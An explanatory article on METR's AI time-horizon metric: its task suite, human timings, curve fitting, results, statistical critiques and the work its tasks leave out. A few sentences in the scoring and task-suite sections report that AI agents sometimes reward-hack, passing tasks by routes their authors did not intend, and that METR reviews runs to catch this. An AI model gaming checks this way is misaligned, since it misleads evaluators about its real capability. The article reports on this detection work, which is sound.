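# What AI time-horizon measures cover and what they miss

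## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon expresses an AI model's capability as a length of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a statistical fit predicts a 50% chance of success. Its 80% time horizon is the same measure for an 80% chance. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should therefore succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

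The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do long pieces of work without supervision. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of their objections to ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with a percentage score) was that each soon becomes too easy, so no single benchmark can compare OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, with Anthropic's 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An outsider also learns little from a benchmark score of 70% about what the model could do at work. Human working time gives a scale from seconds to weeks that anybody can picture. METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI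 performance*, calls the result the most famous chart in AI.

### Task length is not running time

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though readers of the chart often think it means that the model can work alone for two hours. METR explicitly rejects that reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that holds its running estimates. An agent that ran unattended for three days on a simple job would not have a longer time horizon. On the tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages and look things up along the way. METR does not publish exact running times, which vary with the company that hosts the model and the software around it.

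METR also requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up, so a collection of short tasks does not count as a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's standard example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

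The "even chance" of success at a model's horizon reflects both differences between tasks and variation between runs of the same task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every run at around a third, failed on every run at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can expect a second attempt to help with the mixed group, but not with the tasks the model always fails.

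### The task suite

Measuring a time horizon starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that both people and AI agents attempt. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), an existing METR collection, and take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of difficult research-engineering problems in machine learning, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The remaining 66 were new, each a single step of a software developer's work that takes between one and 30 seconds. Models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer, so without these short tasks the chart could not have reached back to 2019.

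In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, generally where the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could too easily pass by a route the author had not intended. The number of tasks with a human time of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

One of the shortest published tasks is to identify which of four files, "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", is a shell script (a file of commands for the operating system). A person who knows the answer needs about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples of the same data in both formats. An eight-hour task is to make a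 program that tests trading strategies on past data run about thirty times faster, by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without losing any of the program's functions. According to Kwa and colleagues, a task could stand alone as a piece of economically relevant work at a length of around one hour.

All of these tasks have a clear goal and come with everything needed to reach it, and a computer program can check the result. Much ordinary work is messier, and models do worse on the messier tasks even within METR's suite.

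METR chose software because it wants advance warning if AI models become able to do the work of the engineers and researchers who build them, since such models could speed up the development of their own successors. Kwa and colleagues accordingly describe the suite as an attempt to capture skills that research and software engineering require. They also point out that many AI developers have promised to base decisions about safeguards on measurements of specific capabilities, so those measurements need to be reliable. Software is also practical to score, because a program can test whether other programs work, and METR can therefore score thousands of attempts without a human judge for each. These reasons do not make software a representative sample of intellectual work, and METR does not present it as one.

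### Timing the people

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. Kwa and colleagues report that these professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, that they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench.

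The human time of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, with failed attempts excluded. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half. A single very slow attempt therefore affects the geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average. RE-Bench tasks are an exception and keep their fixed eight hours.

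For some tasks, METR has no reliable timing and relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It did this for 21 tasks in the original study. This matters most for the longest tasks, because in version 1.1 METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The people timed on each task generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can, but they do not know the project as its regular staff would. METR therefore suggests that a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. METR says that its human times are probably too long for someone who already knows the code, who might need much less time.

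### Running and scoring the models

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it work on a task, METR combines it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools (such as a command line), carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. METR calls this combination an AI agent. Different scaffolds suit different models, so before running the main suite, METR tries out the setup on a small, separate set of tasks and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability.

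Each agent gets six independent runs at every task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. (The original study used about eight runs.) A program scores each run. Many tasks are scored only as pass or fail. For tasks with a range of possible scores, Kwa and colleagues count a run as a pass if it reaches a threshold meant to represent human performance. In HCAST, this threshold is the target that the human participants also had to reach; in RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

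The automatic score can change after review. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to search the runs for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score in a way the task's author did not intend. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles their scores. In principle the runs would take about a day, but METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because of breakdowns, task repairs and the review.

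### From success rates to a time horizon

METR now has, for each model, a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

log-odds(p) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here *t* is the human time of a task in minutes and *p* is the probability that the model completes it. The log-odds of *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 50% and negative when it is below. The number α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and the slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% time horizon the log-odds are zero, so α equals β · log₂(*t*) and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon itself as one of the two numbers to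 estimate.

A model can still succeed at tasks longer than its time horizon. For example, a model might have a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 12 minutes. Its log-odds of success are 0 at 60 minutes and about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) at 12 minutes. These lengths are about 2.32 doublings apart, so the log-odds fall by about 0.60 per doubling. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the 60-minute horizon, so its log-odds are about −1.19 and the predicted success rate is about 23%. For an eight-hour task, the predicted rate is about 14%.

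The same curve would put this model's 99% time horizon at about 17 seconds. METR does not report horizons at such high reliability because it would need many more tasks, most of them extremely short, and a few broken ones could decide the result.

In the original study, the 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, much as in the example, but the gap can be wider. When METR first evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it found a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of almost 11 implies a slope of about 0.4. The model's success rate fell slowly as tasks grew longer, which gave it a record 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was roughly level with those of older models. The 80% horizon is more informative for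 anyone who needs dependable work.

How METR weights tasks and sets their difficulty affects what the result means. Some tasks belong to families of close variants, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine then counts as much as three unrelated tasks, which stops a large family from dominating the curve. The method borrows from item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques for human examinations that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the record of who passed what. Kwa and colleagues instead fix each task's difficulty beforehand, as the time it takes humans. This lets them express the result in hours, but it also makes the measure depend on how well human time tracks difficulty for a model.

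### The results so far

On the original suite, GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. Version 1.1 starts with GPT-4, which had a horizon of a few minutes. The table shows selected models from the January 2026 release. It also includes the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that METR's Ajeya Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), an essay on her own forecasts.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
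|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |

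The January values are probably somewhat too high for the later models. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and it said that month that the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

To estimate the trend across models, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. A straight line on that scale means that horizons double at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), the source of the familiar "every seven months". With the version 1.1 estimates, METR calculates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

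It is hard to say how much of that acceleration is real, because part of the difference from earlier figures comes from the change of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR re-tested models on the new suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

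Even so, the measured pace of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI models given their human time, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the line hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting the trend more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, supports this conclusion.

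By early 2026 the best models were reaching the limit of what the task suite could measure. A time horizon is well determined only if the suite has tasks on both sides of it, some that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The suite had few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed, which is why its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent jump since GPT-5.2, the previous leading model, was real or an artefact. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its page on 8 May 2026, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours" and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

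Most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR had already written in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that much longer ones had to be built. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports new evaluations of models on work relevant to accelerating AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement.

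Newsroom America also describes the plot before the update as showing a doubling every four months. That fits the doubling time of 131 days estimated from data since 2023, but the full series since 2019 still gives about seven months. Any doubling time from the enlarged suite will likewise depend on its starting date. It will also depend on the choice of tasks, since the smaller change of tasks in January shifted the estimated pace by a fifth. The new long tasks make it possible for METR to tell strong models apart again, but the human times for these tasks are estimates that depend more on expert judgement than on timed attempts.

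## Does human working time track difficulty for an AI?

A time horizon in hours is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models, and if difficulty rises with human time at a fairly steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both conditions in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) by reanalysing METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1.

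### Turning ability into hours

Nguyen and Fithian treat the time horizon as a case of capability anchoring, which means expressing an AI's estimated ability in an outside unit, in this case human hours. It takes three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model together, from the record of who passed what. These numbers have no natural unit and only predict how likely a given model is to complete a given task.
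2. Compare the estimated difficulties with the times people took, and fit a curve that converts human time into difficulty.
3. Find the difficulty at which a model has an even chance of success, and use the curve in reverse to read off the matching human time. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The log-odds of success are α − β · θ, where α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a slope that all models share. The model has a 50% chance of success when θ = α/β. If the curve *f* converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty, the logarithm of the horizon is *f*⁻¹(α/β). METR's formula in effect combines the first two steps and assumes that *f* is a straight line, meaning that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

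The idea is older than AI evaluation. Nguyen and Fithian point to the Lexile Framework, which similarly ties reading-ability scores to an outside scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another well-known measure of AI progress, does not convert its scores to an outside unit. It can therefore combine many different benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret than a number of hours.

Whether the hours deserve to be taken at face value is a matter of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures the property people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian break this down into five questions:

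1. Are the tasks representative, so that an AI that solves them is capable in the sense that matters?
2. Are one number for difficulty and one for ability enough to predict who passes what, or would a richer description do much better?
3. Does human time have an objective and relevant meaning, the same for every task, and are the measurements good?
4. Does human time predict how difficult a task is for an AI?
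5. Is the relation the same all along the scale, so that equal differences in the horizon mean equal differences in ability?

They assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two, which they call predictiveness and comparability. Predictiveness fails if one model has a far longer horizon than another but is hardly more likely to succeed at tasks as long as either horizon. Comparability fails if a tenfold increase in the horizon is a large gain in one part of the scale and a small gain in another.

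### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

To test these, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data but was constrained never to fall. Their fuller version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and closely related tasks be unusually hard or easy together. They then predicted results for task families they had left out of the fit. The new versions had better average scores on all 12 accuracy measures than a straight line with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's standard formula on 11 of the 12.

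Across the whole suite, human time predicts difficulty well, judged against a line on which it would account for half of the variation in difficulty. But between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat, so tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models.

Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. By the new estimates, a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length. The new estimates differ from METR's mainly for models from the GPT-4 era. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, they differ substantially, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give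 almost the same estimates.

Human time also misses much of what makes a particular task hard for a model. If success depended only on human time and every run were independent, a model's runs at a task would all pass or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure is 83%. A model tends to pass some tasks repeatedly and fail others that take humans just as long.

Oddly, METR's published values are closer to the abilities from Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version than to the horizons that the same analysis produces. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the ability scale to match METR's as closely as possible, without converting it into human time. The two series almost coincide, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). This is because a model's ability depends on its results on all 228 tasks, so the flat stretch has little influence on it. METR's straight line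 also leaves out the flat stretch, so METR's values end up close to the abilities.

The upward trend does not depend on the conversion into hours, so readers can still use the chart to follow progress. But Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the true relation is not a straight line, METR's numbers should not be called time horizons, though they may be a valuable measure of ability. A "10-minute" model would then rank a certain distance above a "5-minute" model, but would not necessarily complete half of all 10-minute tasks.

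### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a reason why longer tasks should be harder at all. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that an agent that fails at any link fails the whole. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute of human work, success falls off like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

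success = 2^(−t/T50)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and T50 is the model's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task therefore has only a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour task, even if it splits the task in two, because it has to complete both halves.

This account predicts the horizon at any other success rate. Setting success to 0.8 gives *t* = T50 · log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 of T50. The 90% horizon would be about a seventh of T50 and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the account predicts:

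| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | T50 | 0.32 × T50 | 0.32 | Ord |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | Ord |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, version 1.1 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 | METR |

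Ord considered 0.25 close enough to his prediction, given the noise. The values for the two later models are much further from it. Taken literally, they suggest that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

But a constant risk within each task could produce the same pattern. Ord notes that some tasks are probably riskier per minute than others, and with a mixture of such tasks, the success rate falls more slowly at long lengths than it would with any single half-life. Errors in the human times have a similar effect, because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy ones among the long. When Alexander Barry corrected for such errors in a March 2026 analysis for METR, his estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 became 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, which raised the ratio to 0.17.

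Ord compared his curve with METR's only by eye and called for a formal test. Barry later tried a Weibull curve, which includes Ord's as a special case but also allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during the task. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve did. METR's data are therefore compatible with more than one account of why agents fail.

People in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from their own mistakes. But the group also included people of different ability, and mixing abilities slows the decline in success rate, just as mixing tasks does.

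### Where human time is a poor guide

The relation can be much weaker outside METR's suite. METR found a low correlation between human time and success when it applied its method to questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026) by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on a broad range of labour-market tasks. Human time was a poor predictor of success on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian add that a single difficulty scale may still be useful for such work, even if hours are the wrong unit.

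SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, provides a counterexample in software as well. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the time-horizon measure, Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original study, writes that a job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work in it. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and he does not know why. This is weaker evidence than a set of timed jobs would be, since clients also pay for urgency or rare skills, but the jobs are the same kind of work as METR's tasks.

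Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives examples of human working time both understating and overstating how hard a task is for an AI. In now-dated figures for OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a computer desktop, people needed a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems of the day succeeded a little over 40% of the time. The same generation of systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

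Within one company's research work, agents' success depended on the type of task as well as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That is a slower decline than Ord's rule implies, since squaring 46% gives 21%. Success varied more between types of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These types may also differ in typical length, but knowing a task's type would still help a manager predict whether an agent will finish it more than knowing whether it takes three hours or six.

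### Errors in the human times

Human time and difficulty are more strongly linked on METR's tasks, but METR knows the human times only roughly. For 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, the times are expert estimates rather than measurements, and METR revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it released that version.

Barry measured the error by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's likely true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging over several attempts reduces the error, but the longest tasks rarely have several attempts.

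Even purely random errors in the human times bias the horizons upward. Tasks rank among the longest partly because their recorded times came out too long, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. To estimate this effect, Barry added more random error to the human times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to a world without error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggests a 50% time horizon 25% to 40% shorter than the published one, though he is very unsure of the figure and cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some models still had horizons above eight hours. A few wildly exaggerated task lengths therefore cannot explain the long horizons.

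Failed human attempts push in the opposite direction. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR's averages include only successes. Kwa defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, though he accepts that counting failures would make the measured times longer. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

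Such an error is conceivable, because human times depend on who is timed. In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Witkin objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Kwa agrees that leading engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR timed, and he estimates that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. He thinks it matters most that METR applies one convention throughout. That answers the objection for comparisons between models, but it does not settle whether a horizon is really four hours or eight.

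### Few long tasks and a sensitive curve

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these errors, and a handful of long tasks can decide the result. When he excluded METR's public tasks, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every run of one of these tasks and succeeded in a quarter to a half of its runs at three others, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its runs at all four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine because the model is generally good at this kind of optimisation work.

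The shape of METR's curve is another problem. It predicts almost certain success at very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Barry showed this by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves give 50% horizons for this model that differ by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of two. Most give a lower 50% horizon than METR's curve, though generally within its wide confidence interval.

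Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's average success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. Moss therefore distinguished between the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty and the length at which it averages 80% across all tasks of that length. Users need to know the second, which he estimated at 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the 15 minutes METR had reported.

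Researchers who work with METR replied that its curve already reflects the average, because the fit includes every run at every task of a given length, hard or easy. Moss conceded that he was wrong to say METR's method described the typical task, but he still doubted that it captured the average properly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The claim of a tenfold error therefore looks too strong. But two careful analyses of nearly the same data disagree widely about the 80% horizon, so it deserves little trust as a guide to dependable performance.

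### Does the trend survive?

METR's main defence is that none of this matters much for the long-run trend. Kwa writes that the most important results were the slope of that trend and the projection that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The arithmetic supports him. The longest tasks in the original study are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a span of about 13 doublings. Suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks but increasingly too high for longer ones, until they are double the correct value for the longest. The true span is then about 12 doublings, and the estimated doubling time changes by only about 8%. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A commenter on another critique,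 *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), notes that many different curves give the same exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either.

The defence is weaker when applied to the recent pace of growth and to forecasts. Kwa cites his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the times for hard tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than the published trend.

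Moss's other main finding is that four patterns of growth fit the version 1.1 data about equally well: steady exponential growth, two that can accelerate and one that levels off. With steady growth, models would on average reach a one-month horizon in September 2028, and with the faster-accelerating curve in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the two dates are July 2032 and December 2029. A commenter from METR objected that most of these curves would fit the results since 2019 badly, but the four still fitted about equally well when Moss added the older models.

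All these projections assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond the tasks METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. The relation could flatten again for tasks of several days, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and the horizon could then rise sharply with little gain in ability. It could also become steeper, which would make real progress look like a slowdown.

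## What the choice of tasks leaves out

METR needs tasks that it can run thousands of times, score by computer and give to a stranger without a briefing. These requirements make a time horizon practical to measure, but each one excludes some kind of ordinary work. When METR announced the original study in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it acknowledged that AI systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their rapid progress corresponded to real-world impact.

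### What each requirement removes

A program can check whether a script converts a file correctly, but not whether a research plan is worth pursuing. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring restricts the form of an answer, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgements. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals may change during a project, and people may still disagree at the end about whether they did it well. Kwa and colleagues also read 63 failed runs by two older models and found that the agents seemed to struggle most where they had no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves.

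Each task also has to be self-contained, so that a contractor or an AI agent can start on it at once. This excludes work that relies on knowledge people build up by working on the same thing for years. Kwa and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps, using a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the staff's times would predict. On work like this, a model with a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would have an even chance of completing jobs that take experienced staff only about 7 to 24 minutes.

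None of the tasks involves dealing with other autonomous agents. Kwa and colleagues expect that coordinating or competing with others would make tasks harder. Five tasks in the original suite come closest to competition because they require code robust to an adversary, but the agent never has to negotiate a deadline or respond to a competitor who changes strategy.

The suite also has very few tasks in which a single error ruins the attempt. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR's researchers explain that this is partly because such tasks would have made the human timings more expensive. METR would have had to pay for more attempts to get a successful one. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, so the problem usually stays the same while a slow agent works. The scoring also treats all failures alike. An agent that leaves a program unfinished and one that destroys the data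 it was working on both fail, although an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

Few of the tasks require an agent to economise on limited resources. METR has since tried to measure this separately with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results, which come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that people need about 16 hours of work to speed up the training by 1%, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

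The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain, and the contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Still, agents that do well with small budgets can fall behind people as the budget grows, and an ordinary time horizon does not capture this. The speedrun tests only part of what the suite leaves out, because its results are still decided by measured time.

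### Messier tasks within the suite

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness, using 16 features of difficult real work, such as limited resources, a novel problem and a changing environment. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight.

Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on both. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off. These results are METR's best evidence that the trend is not limited to tidy tasks.

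The evidence suggests that a moderate amount of mess does not slow progress, but no task had nine or more of the messiness features, so the comparison cannot show whether more mess would. Every task in METR's suite is also scored automatically, and none involves another autonomous agent, so comparing the tasks cannot show how much difference human judgement or a rival would make.

If messiness lowers models' success rates without slowing their progress, their horizons on messy work trail their horizons on METR's tasks by a fixed delay. For example, if horizons on some kind of messy work are a tenth as long, catching up to the current horizon on METR's tasks takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 207 days, or 14 months at one every 131 days. If progress on messy work is also slower, the delay grows over time. Kwa and colleagues found little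 evidence of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they say that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

METR also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source software projects. The time horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The faster pace is partly an artefact of the benchmark's estimated human times, which are too short for the easiest problems. The benchmark tests models on real code, but it includes only well-specified problems that a program could check, so it hardly tests open-ended work.

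### Tasks that call for judgement

METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and the METR researchers who scored these evaluations considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same account also gives a more favourable result, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America does not explain what the bar is. Both results can be true if a design can be competent enough to pass without being one METR would want to use. On that reading, models have improved considerably at this work but have not yet produced anything of practical value to METR's researchers.

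Models may also improve faster on METR's usual tasks than on judgement because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new research direction. Tasks that a computer can check are convenient for METR as well as for training, so a suite of them is likely to overrepresent the work at which AI models improve fastest.

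Adding judgement tasks does not quickly produce a second trend line. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Records of what agents do for their users avoid some of these problems, because nobody designed the tasks for a test. OpenAI published such data in September 2026. It used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks from its own researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

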